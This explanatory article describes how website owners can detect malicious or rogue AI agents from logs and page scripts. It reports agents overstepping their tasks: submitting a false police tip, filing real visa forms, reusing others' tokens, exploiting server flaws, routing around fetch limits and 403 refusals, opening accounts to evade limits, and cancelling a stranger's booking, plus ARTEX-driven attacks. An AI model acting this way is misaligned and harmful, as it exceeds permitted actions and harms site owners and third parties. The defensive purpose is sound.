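# Detecting malicious or rogue behaviour by AI agents on websites

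## What a website can see of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. People use agents to book flights, compare prices, fill in forms and test software, often on websites that belong to somebody else. Detecting malicious or rogue behaviour by agents means using the traces a visit leaves to work out whether an agent was there and whether it did harm.

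Three parties hold different evidence about an agent's behaviour: the developer, which trains the agent's model; the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running; and the site owner, who runs the website it acts on. One company can be both developer and operator. Anthropic was both on 18 July 2026, when it had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On one of those pages, the model filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide with an invented witness account and submitted it. The police had the tip in their records but no reason to connect it with an AI company.

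### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a representation of the page and chooses an action, a program carries out the action, and the changed page goes back to the model. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts agents by whether the model receives screenshots, the page's underlying structure as text, or both.

The model never interacts directly with the website. In the setup OpenAI documents for its current models, the operator's program sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions, such as clicking a point 405 pixels across and 157 down, then typing "penguin". The operator's program performs these actions in a real browser and sends back a screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no more actions.

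Very little of this reaches the site. The task and the model's reasoning stay with the operator and the developer. The operator's machine takes screenshots of its own screen, which sends nothing to the site. Typing into a box usually sends nothing until the agent submits the form. The web server receives requests, the messages a browser sends to fetch a page or image or to submit a form. One click can trigger dozens of requests, because the new page loads its own images and scripts, while ten rounds of the loop spent reading a long article may trigger none.

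The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the number of decisions an agent makes, and an even poorer one for newer agents. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write short programs that operate the browser. One such program can perform many actions without the model choosing each in turn.

### One line of a server log

A web server normally writes a line to its log for every request. The invented line below follows a common format described in *Log Files*, a manual page for the widely used web server Apache.

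```
203.0.113.24 - - [12/Nov/2026:23:31:07 -0500] "POST /tips/submit HTTP/1.1"
200 512 "https://tips.example/case/1042" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0;
Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/144.0.0.0
Safari/537.36"
```

The first field is the network address from which the request arrived. If the visitor connects through a proxy (a machine that relays traffic for others), the server logs the proxy's address instead of the visitor's. Agents make this field harder to use. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) sent six agents to websites built for the study. The agents that ran on the researchers' own machines arrived from the same university network as the human visitors. Some cloud-hosted agents came from data centres, and others came through proxies on home connections.

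The two hyphens are empty identity fields. The second would hold a user name if the visitor had logged in through the server's own password check. The next field is the time, to the second, with the offset from universal time. The gaps between the times on successive lines from one visitor show how quickly it makes requests.

The part in quotation marks contains the method (POST), the path on the site (/tips/submit) and the protocol version. The number 200 is the response code. Codes beginning with 2 mean the request succeeded, 3 that the server redirected the visitor, 4 that there was a problem with the request, and 5 that there was a problem with the server. A long run of codes in the 400s from one address may come from a visitor probing for weaknesses, or from a site with many broken links. The two fields after the code give the size of the reply in bytes and the page the visitor reports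 coming from.

The last item is the user-agent string, in which the visiting software identifies itself. The string doesn't have to be true, and RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that defines these messages, only encourages programs not to use the names of other products. Wang and colleagues point out that many agents drive an ordinary browser built on Chromium, the software underneath Google Chrome, so they send the same string as millions of people. The string in the example could therefore describe the browser accurately and still omit the language model controlling it.

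The line also lacks the text of the tip. The server passes the contents of a form to the program behind it, which might store them in a database or send them by email. An investigator has to look wherever the program put them to learn what a visitor wrote.

A site owner can collect more detail by putting a script in the page. The script used in *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) logged where the visitor clicked and on what kind of element, how far the page scrolled, each keypress, and the time of each event to the millisecond. A script can also collect pointer movement and browser properties such as screen size, time zone and installed fonts. Typing data can help distinguish agents from people. Wang and colleagues often saw people press the next key before releasing the last, while several of the agents pasted whole passages or set a field's value directly, leaving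 no typing rhythm to measure.

However, scripts work only if the visitor's software runs them. Fayolle and colleagues left general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini out of their experiment because these typically fetched pages with bare requests and ran no scripts. An agent working from a command line can do the same. The owner then has little more than the log, although a missing script record is informative when the user-agent string identifies the visitor as a normal browser.

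Matching browser data to log lines also takes work. Fayolle and colleagues matched them by address, user-agent string and a cookie (a small identifier that the site stores in the browser), within a window of two minutes. They knew when to look because they had launched the visits themselves, but the owner of a busy site doesn't know when an agent will visit.

### Requests that read and requests that write

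The method at the start of the quoted request matters to an investigator because it shows what kind of action the visitor requested. A visitor uses GET to request a copy of something, typically a page, and POST to send the site something to process, such as a completed form or a forum message. *HTTP Semantics* calls GET and a few other methods "safe", meaning essentially read-only, because the visitor does not ask for anything on the server to change. The distinction exists partly so that automated programs can follow links without causing damage.

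Some sites let GET requests change or delete content, although GET is meant only for reading. The HTTP standard gives the example of editing software that deletes a page when a visitor opens a link ending in "page?do=delete", and it makes the site owner responsible for disabling such links. An agent could delete content on such a site just by opening links, and the log would show only GET requests.

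Reading can also do harm in more ordinary ways, for instance when a visitor copies a whole archive or opens records that a faulty setting has left exposed, and most writing is normal use of the site. Still, writing requests are a sensible place to start looking for damage, because they leave something behind that other people may act on. The instructions in the Philadelphia test did not fully cover them. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or sending anything "destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A technical block on writing requests would not have depended on how the model interpreted "destructive".

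### Three vantage points

The operator and the developer see parts of the loop that never reach the site. The operator's view consists of tool calls, which are the model's requests for a tool to do something, such as click a button or run a command.

| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Requests, the contents of submitted forms, and events that a script in the page records | The agent's instructions, the model's reasoning, and what the agent does on other sites |
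| Operator | The instructions, the tool calls and what came back from them | What the site did with a request afterwards, and any reasoning that the developer withholds |
| Developer | Text and images sent to the model, the actions it returned, and in some cases its written reasoning | The site's own records, and any purpose the operator kept out of the instructions |

The table describes what each party could see if it kept the records. An operator who uses a finished product, such as a browser with a built-in agent, sees only the tool-call details that the product displays. A developer can see a lot. For example, OpenAI's toolkit sends the company the page text or screenshots that the agent collects, so OpenAI may temporarily hold a copy of the site as the agent saw it. The developer loses this access when an operator downloads a model and runs it on private hardware, as Lugoloobi and colleagues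 did with several of their 14 models, because the tool calls and reasoning no longer have to pass through the developer's systems.

A site owner learns of an action when the request arrives, after the agent has acted. An operator or developer can step in earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

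Access to evidence of an agent's behaviour helps only if someone reviews it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the instructions and the record of the Philadelphia run from the start, but did not find the tip in its test logs until 28 September, ten weeks later. The police had the tip all that time, but the email notifying them of it had gone to spam.

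### Four separate questions

Detecting AI agents on a website involves at least four separate questions: whether a visitor is automated, whether it is an AI agent, whose it is, and whether it is doing harm.

Automated visits to websites are common and often harmless. Fayolle and colleagues cite industry estimates that bots, meaning automated visitors of every kind, make up between 30% and 50% of web traffic, and that harmful bots account for about 14%. Other bots include search engine indexers and services that check whether a site is still up. Most bots follow a fixed script and don't use a language model, so evidence of automation does not show that a visitor is an AI agent.

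A site owner might learn which model an agent uses without learning who is running it, since thousands of operators can rent the same model. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who searched for more sites like an abandoned German wiki on which agents had been posting. They could read the agents' messages, but for most of the new sites they could not tell who was behind the agents.

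Identifying a visitor as an AI agent does not show whether the visit is harmful. A real witness in Philadelphia might find the police form hard to use and ask an agent to send a true account of what she saw. The agent could run on the same model that sent the false tip in July, and the server could log the same method, path and response code. A perfect agent detector would give both visits the same label, and blocking all agents would lose a tip the police would want. To tell the visits apart, the police would have to investigate whether the account is true or learn what the agent had been asked to do, which only the operator and perhaps the developer have on record.

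A malicious agent does harm because its operator directs it to. A rogue agent takes harmful or unauthorised actions that its operator did not intend. This definition of a rogue agent is broader than what Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog calls agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. An agent can also go rogue because its task was loosely worded, as in Philadelphia, because a hostile page contained text planted to mislead it, or because of a mistake in how its environment was set up. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

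A rogue agent and a malicious one may look identical to the owner of a system that the agent has broken into. The difference matters mostly for what the owner does next. The operator of a rogue agent has good reason to stop it once someone gets in touch, but contacting a malicious operator reveals that the site has noticed the agent.

Three figures describe how well a detector of harmful agents works. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful agents that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless visits that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged visits that are harmful. When harmful visits are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can have low precision. Researchers also report these measures for detectors built for other purposes. Wang and colleagues built theirs to recognise agents regardless of intent, so a high score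 is no evidence that it can pick out the harmful ones.

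## Signs that an agent is overstepping its task

Many of the rogue agents that came to light in 2026 began with routine tasks, such as looking up a statistic or filling in a practice form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its own models' actions into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches pages for them. Park's Korean summary of the findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), points out that the cases described in detail arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, none of which called for an attack.

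Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete its task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. A site owner should therefore look closely at what a visitor does after something goes wrong. Sometimes the obstacle appears in the site's log as an error code or a failed login. In other cases it arises on the side of the agent's operator, and the site owner sees only the strange behaviour that follows.

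### Writing where a visitor should only read

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026. The agents had a practice version of the form, but it failed to load, and they went to the real one. Anthropic has not named the agency. Fortune mentions only an undisclosed government website where the model submitted forms when it should have stopped before submitting them.

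The department received 20 applications with parts missing. An official could have learned little from any one of them, since people often make mistakes on long forms. A batch of applications that lack the same parts, or that share an address or a timing pattern, would be more suspicious. Even a batch would not have shown the official the error behind the applications, which was in Anthropic's records. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, most of the cases in the company's report came from a review, begun in July, of its test transcripts (the step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did). Anthropic published the report on 9 October, more than four months after the applications were sent in May.

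Agents can also overstep by writing on a site where writing is normal when their own instructions or settings allow only reading. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes agents that kept posting on a German wiki after the administrator began deleting their pages. The administrator could not see the read-only restriction, but could see that somebody kept replacing deleted pages.

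### Submitting false information

The Philadelphia police learned about the false homicide tip 81 days after Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Until then, the tip had been in the website's records, marked as spam.

The spam filter kept detectives from spending time on an invented witness, but it also meant that nobody at the department read the tip and wondered where it had come from. A site owner looking for agents should search rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. A run of similar attempts would also collect among the rejected submissions.

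False information is a hard sign to use because a web server's log doesn't show whether a submission is true. The site's owner has to compare the submission with information from elsewhere. For example, police who receive a tip through their website could check whether the contact details work and whether the places and times fit what they already know about the case. A tip that fails those checks might still come from a confused witness or a malicious neighbour. Police forces received false tips long before AI agents existed, so a false tip is better evidence that something is wrong than that an agent sent it.

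### Using somebody else's key

Many services give each user a key or token, a string of characters that a program sends with its requests to show it has permission. Park describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 found an access token for a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly. Rijo mentions a model that queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Agents also reused keys for the FBI's crime-statistics service in 2026.

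A server normally accepts a stolen or borrowed key and logs a success, so the site owner has to look at the surrounding requests. When a person opens a map page, the browser fetches the page, its images and its scripts, and then requests the map data. A program that goes straight to the data leaves only the data requests in the log. The owner can also check the key's history. If a key has been used from one office for two years and is then used from a data centre to request different material at ten times the usual rate, somebody else may have it.

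The legitimate holder of a key may be the first to notice that someone else is using it. Services often limit the number of requests made with each key, so the holder's program may suddenly stop working because a stranger has used up the allowance. But a key can also turn up on a new machine or with a new user for innocent reasons. People move their programs to new machines, share a key with colleagues, or copy an example from a public web page with the key still in it.

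### Opening accounts

The best-documented case of overstepping comes from a hacking test rather than an errand like those above. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had acted against real targets during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

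AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. While looking for a way into the simulated network, the model reused a token that another lab's agent had left in public view. The token was for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to OpenAI, the model also tried to recover accounts and get around request limits, and it registered accounts with outside internet infrastructure companies. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that an agent in the tests created fake online identities.

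Each outside company gained what looked like a new customer. A sign-up alone is useless as a sign of overstepping, because every business wants sign-ups, but the sequence of actions around it is more informative. A visitor who fails to recover an existing account, hits a request limit and then opens a new account is using the new account to get around an obstacle. Some people do this too, usually to get a second free trial. AISI could tell the behaviour was unauthorised because it had set the task and could follow the agents across several companies' services, while each company saw only its own part.

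### Continuing after a refusal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal.

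The agent did not reach individual medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI knew about the breach before the government did, and that officials heard of it only after almost three months. The company apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have done more to notify the government in the days after the discovery.

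A statistics portal exists to let visitors download public files. Its owner needs to find the point at which a visitor moves from those files to something it has no permission to see. The invented log below, shortened to times, addresses and response codes, shows one way this can happen.

```
09:14:02   GET /statistics/medicines      200
09:14:09   GET /statistics/by-supplier    403
09:14:13   GET /data/by-supplier          404
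09:14:16   GET /reports/by-supplier       404
09:14:21   GET /archive/by-supplier       200
```

The first request succeeds. The second gets a 403, which means the server understood the request but refused it. The visitor then asks for the same material at three other addresses. Two don't exist (404), and the third returns a file the owner may have forgotten about. All five lines are GET requests, so a search for attempts to change the site would miss them.

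Outdated links also produce many 404 errors, especially after an owner reorganises a site. When a search engine's indexer follows old links, its failures will normally involve many subjects. In the example, the failures all concern one subject and come seconds after a refusal. A curious person might make the same requests by hand, though probably more slowly.

An agent may overstep its task after an ordinary error as well as after a deliberate refusal. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a scientific analysis that depended on a public tool hosted by a university. When the tool returned an error, Park reports, the model exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran its calculation there. In a case like that, the owner may first notice a fault in its own service, then requests that an ordinary user of the tool would have no reason to make. Data providers are natural places to look for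 such behaviour, since the research group Transluce reported in September 2026 that agents had been probing them. The same month, OpenAI disclosed information about its agents' activity on US government sites.

Some overstepping is easier to see in a site's business records than in its web log. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant used a security flaw to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

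Every request in that episode could have returned a success code, but the gym's booking system would have contained reservations that its own rules did not allow and a cancellation that the customer never made. Owners can search for such records without knowing anything about AI, though they will also find bugs and exceptions that staff made by hand. The customer who lost the place had the best chance of noticing, since the cancellation would have looked ordinary to the gym.

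### Fetching one address thousands of times

A very large number of requests for one address can come from a single agent stuck in a loop or from many agents that each make only a few. Park explains that developers run the same test task hundreds or thousands of times because a model does it slightly differently each time. If the answer is on one small website and each attempt opens the page three times, a thousand attempts would produce 3,000 requests. No single agent would have exceeded its task, although together they may slow the site down or cost its owner money.

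Counting an agent's attempts by visitor is unreliable, particularly if they arrive from different network addresses. Counting by page works better. A site owner can look for a page whose traffic has jumped without a matching rise in visits to the rest of the site, then check whether the visits follow the same path.

Services that agents use as tools are especially exposed. Several Claude models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get past a limit in their own page-fetching tool. Anthropic first found this internally, but the operator of one such service, da.gd, also contacted the company, according to Park. This is one of the few cases in which the owner of an affected site contacted the developer about the problem. Because the limit was in Anthropic's tool and not in da.gd's service, the agents' requests would have looked like ordinary use to da.gd.

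The usual innocent cause of repeated fetching is a program that checks whether a page is still up. Such programs tend to fetch the page at fixed intervals for months, whereas a batch of test runs should start abruptly and end when the testing does. Traffic from a newly popular link also starts abruptly, but readers who follow the link will usually load the page's images and visit other parts of the site.

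### How much the known cases can tell

The developer or tester found most of these cases in its own records, and the site owners heard about them afterwards. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how often an agent on an ordinary task oversteps, or how many such agents a site owner would catch by searching for a particular sign.

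AISI's figure of 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the institute had asked for hacking and the model was running without its usual safeguards. The known cases come largely from companies' internal tests, partly because companies have been searching those tests. Rijo reports that Anthropic was still working through a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts in October. Nobody has made a comparable search of the errands that private users give their assistants, though the gym booking suggests that one would find cases.

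### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Researchers disagree about whether to call agents that overstep in these ways "rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI, said that agents asked to hack had followed their instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, stressed that the agents had chosen methods their operators did not want.

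Mitchell's objection has some merit in the AISI case. The institute gave the agents a hacking task and an open internet connection without explicitly telling them how they could use it. According to OpenAI, AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. An organisation that doesn't specify the limits of a task shares some of the blame when an agent oversteps them.

Hobbhahn argues that a goal does not justify every way of reaching it. He told Scientific American that attacking an outside firm, as OpenAI agents did when they breached the AI company Hugging Face during a test, was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. An agent should recognise this without a written rule.

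The two positions are compatible if "rogue" describes an action that the operator did not intend, whatever caused it. Mitchell mainly explains why the agents acted as they did, while Hobbhahn describes what their operators would have accepted. Mitchell's explanation fits the ordinary errands less well. The agent looking up spending on medicines had not been asked to hack anything, and the agents with the visa forms only had to stop before the last step.

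The disagreement matters for prevention because operators can write better instructions if poor ones are to blame. Anthropic thinks some of its cases might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network use, but Park notes the company's caveat that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Anthropic therefore also relies on training and on classifiers that block actions. Site owners can't improve the instructions other people give their agents, so they have to plan for agents with poor ones.

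### What conduct shows about intent

Intent is hard to establish, even for investigators with a full transcript. SecurityWeek describes Anthropic's analysis of a model that had attacked real systems during a security exercise. The model treated those systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1%. When the investigators asked it afterwards, it consistently said it had believed its actions were authorised.

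Anthropic also edited a transcript from a Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. An agent that mistakes a real company for a practice target may therefore send the same requests as one that suspects the company is real and continues anyway. The system's owner sees only the requests, so they may be unable to tell which kind of agent sent them.

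A visitor's conduct can still support some narrower conclusions. The log can show that the visitor continued after the server refused it, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. It can also show what material the visitor wanted and whether the visits stopped once it had the material, and it may show attempts to delete records. In the incidents it examined, Anthropic found that its models kept to the exercise they had been given and never tried to hide evidence of their actions. A visitor that takes one table of figures and doesn't hide its activity fits that pattern, but so does a careless thief who wanted the table. A narrow target and a lack of concealment are therefore only weak evidence of a rogue agent.

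A site owner cannot tell from the log whether the operator asked for the action, worded the task loosely or forbade it. It makes sense to record the conduct first ("20 incomplete applications, all missing the same page") and avoid the word "rogue" until the operator or developer has produced the instructions. An owner who starts from a theory about intent may also stop looking too early, for example after checking only the visitors that seem hostile.

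The table pairs each sign with the innocent explanation an owner should rule out first. These explanations are judgements, since nobody has published how often each one is correct.

| Sign | Example | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting forms or posting where the visitor was expected only to read | 20 incomplete visa applications | A person using the form badly, or a member of staff testing it |
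| Submitting false information | The Philadelphia homicide tip | A mistaken or dishonest person, or ordinary spam |
| Using a key issued to somebody else | The local government map token | The holder has changed machines or shared the key with a colleague |
| Opening an account after a failed recovery or a request limit | GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | A customer who has forgotten a password or wants another free trial |
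| Trying other routes after a refusal or an error | The Mythos Preview analysis on a university server | Outdated links, or a person retrying a page that seems broken |
| Leaving a record that the site's rules should prevent | The gym bookings | A software bug, or an exception made by staff |
| Fetching one address thousands of times | Repeated runs of one test task | A program checking that the page is still up |

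## Signs of an attack run by AI agents

The agents that sent visa forms and looked up medicine spending had harmless tasks, but other operators use agents to break into systems on purpose. On 5 December 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published a warning about such attacks, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*. It lists three common characteristics: faster decisions, rapid changes to requests that have failed, and the use of newly discovered credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens.

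The FBI calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. An earlier notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), uses the term for agents that run on widely available models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend US civilian networks, also uses "super intelligence", so it helps to search for both that term and "AI" when looking for official warnings.

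### How the signs follow from the agent loop

An agent can interpret an unfamiliar response from a site and act on it within seconds, because its loop feeds each result back to the model. A person attacking by hand can also read an error message and respond to it, but more slowly, while a fixed script is fast but does only what its author planned for. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the security testing company TrustedSec, treats this follow-up as the useful change, since scanning tools could already carry out the first step.

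Suppose a search page rejects a request because a region code is missing. A script whose author didn't know about the code sends the same faulty request for every item on its list. A person reads the error, finds the code and tries again after a minute or so. An agent adds the code after a few seconds. If the page then rejects the date, the agent corrects that too, and an operator running enough copies can do the same on twenty other pages at once.

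Scripts have always sent requests faster than people can, so a high request rate doesn't indicate an AI agent. The FBI refers to the speed of decisions, which a site owner can't observe directly. The owner can approximate it by measuring the time between a response containing useful information and the visitor's first request that uses it.

The same measurement works for credentials. TrustedSec explains that when an agent finds a password in an exposed file, it can then test whether the password is valid and what it gives access to. Testing it takes one more turn of the agent's loop. The FBI doesn't say how soon the attempt comes, but a delay of seconds would fit an agent better than a person, who may collect several passwords before trying any. A script that gathers leaked keys can test them just as quickly if they are in a format its author expected.

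Harmless agents correct their failed requests as quickly as malicious ones do. Logging in with a password from an exposed file is much stronger evidence of harm, because few honest visitors would do it. The agent's operator may still not have intended it, as when a Claude model found and used a token for a local government's map site.

### ARTEX and the traces it leaves

Most of the FBI's specific indicators concern ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator supplies a target and an objective, a planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The agents record their findings in a graph that they all share. A password that one worker finds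 in a file may therefore be used in a login attempt from another address, so a site owner looking for the password's first use should search for activity on the account as well as for the visitor who opened the file.

Criminals and spies were using ARTEX by August. The FBI links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Autumn-27 withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

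The FBI describes several traces that an ARTEX attack may leave:

- a sudden burst of traffic, including requests to many APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) in quick succession
- the word "artex" in user-agent strings, for example "artex-auth-pentest", or in file names
- related names that differ only by a running number
- new account names created within seconds

A burst is the least specific of these signs. The FBI notes that other agent frameworks also query many APIs in succession, and an ordinary scanner or a badly written script can produce a burst too. Accounts created within seconds of each other suggest a program created them, but a company importing a list of new employees creates accounts the same way. The owner can usually find out which happened by asking whoever manages the accounts.

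The name "artex" is much more specific. Few visitors would have it in their user-agent string by accident, so the main innocent explanation is an authorised test. But attackers can remove it very easily, and the FBI warns that they may change the string after the initial reconnaissance, when they map the target's sites and services. A search for "artex" might then find only the first few minutes of an attack that lasted hours. An owner who gets a match should note the address, the time and any account names, then look for the same visitor under a different string.

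The replacement string may itself be odd. According to the FBI, it may contain a copied domain name and a reassuring word such as "authorized" or "security-scan". A busy administrator might then assume that a colleague had ordered a test, but only the organisation's own records can show whether anyone gave permission.

The announcement also lists about 100 network addresses. The FBI advises organisations to investigate them before blocking any, because hosting companies reassign addresses and one that an attacker used in October may now belong to a harmless customer. The date of a visit matters as much as the address, so a listed address that tried hundreds of passwords in October deserves attention, but the same address loading a product page the following spring probably doesn't. Even a match from the right period may not mean that ARTEX was used, since Cisco Talos found various other tools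 on addresses associated with it.

The absence of these traces is only weak evidence that AI agents have not attacked a site. An operator can rename the program, rent new addresses and create accounts more slowly, and the FBI does not say what share of ARTEX attacks left each trace.

### The people behind the agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group linked to China had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against more than two dozen organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and people had to step in at only four to six critical decision points, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, when it detected suspicious activity on its own service. Unlike any single target, it could see that one group was directing work against many organisations.

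AI-assisted attacks soon became very fast. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who went from first entry to full control of a company's rented cloud systems in eight minutes on 28 November 2025. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that in 2026 Google's researchers found that attackers had used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

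ARTEX then let one operator work on many targets at once. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes one such campaign to a group that ran ARTEX on DeepSeek and a second commercial model. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The agents changed route when blocked and avoided machines with monitoring software. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), which a company hosting the model might have noticed.

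A person still directs these campaigns. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intrusion in which the attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, while specialised agents did the work, shared results and adapted. A log of such an attack might show bursts of rapid activity separated by pauses while the agents wait for a decision. This pattern is only a guess based on that division of labour, and a pause could equally mean that the attacker was taking a break.

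When an attack mixes people, agents and ordinary scripts, it is hard to tell afterwards which of them did what. Microsoft concluded that an AI agent had driven an attack on ConnectWise, a software company whose backup service gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says Huntress' own records are consistent with that conclusion, but describes the activity in them as scripted tooling steered by an operator. A skilled person with good scripts could leave much the same evidence as an AI agent.

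### Whether detection needs new signals

In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated 30 November 2026, CISA says that ARTEX and similar programs let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by a greater variety of routes, without changing the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. CISA bases this on numerous incidents it observed and responded to in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. It asks defenders to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system, all of which security teams could have watched for before language models existed.

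Several accounts of real attacks support CISA. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows". Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports a case in which one attacker did weeks of work in 72 hours, but the security company Sygnia found only familiar techniques. TrustedSec says the traffic is familiar too, because agents mostly run the scanning tools that attackers already used.

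If CISA is right, many organisations already have the alerts they need but read them too late. The FBI describes ARTEX traffic as noisy enough to set off alerts, and in one instance the agents made more than 500 requests looking for hidden parts of a website. But a three-hour intrusion that starts at ten in the evening ends before the morning shift arrives. An organisation that reviews its logs once a day would need to read them continuously, or let software isolate a system without waiting for a person.

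An organisation would need to read the logs of more of its applications. Attackers used to ignore most small, custom-built web applications because studying one took hours and what they learned was useless elsewhere. TrustedSec argues that agents can study these applications with little effort. The FBI has seen ARTEX succeed against supplier portals, old services and staff applications that get less protection than an organisation's main site. Attacks on these systems may leave entirely conventional signs, but often nobody is reading the logs.

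The case for new signals is that agents can evade conventional rules, which count events. A rule might raise an alarm after ten failed logins from one address, or after a hundred identical requests. An agent that changes its request after each failure produces few identical ones, and several agents working from different addresses can each stay below the limit. To catch them, a detector would have to link the requests into a sequence and recognise that each one responds to the result of the last. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls such attacks "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions", which suggests a bigger change than CISA describes, though Google too is referring mainly to speed.

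Agent frameworks also leave traces that a person working by hand probably wouldn't. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, recurring "zz" strings, and identifiers called intent IDs that leaked into the evidence. An investigator can search for an odd string much more easily than for a pattern of reasoning. However, the next version of the program may not produce that string, and an operator who learns that defenders are counting commands can run fewer. TrustedSec notes that operators can give up speed and breadth to be quieter, though running many agents in parallel will still create a lot of traffic.

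For an owner who wants to stop an intrusion, CISA's answer is better supported. The attacks on record used known techniques and produced a lot of conspicuous activity, and an owner can close an account that a stranger has taken over without knowing whether a language model is involved. But investigators find conspicuous attacks more easily than quiet ones, so the known cases can't show how well the old signals work against an operator who tells the agents to go slowly.

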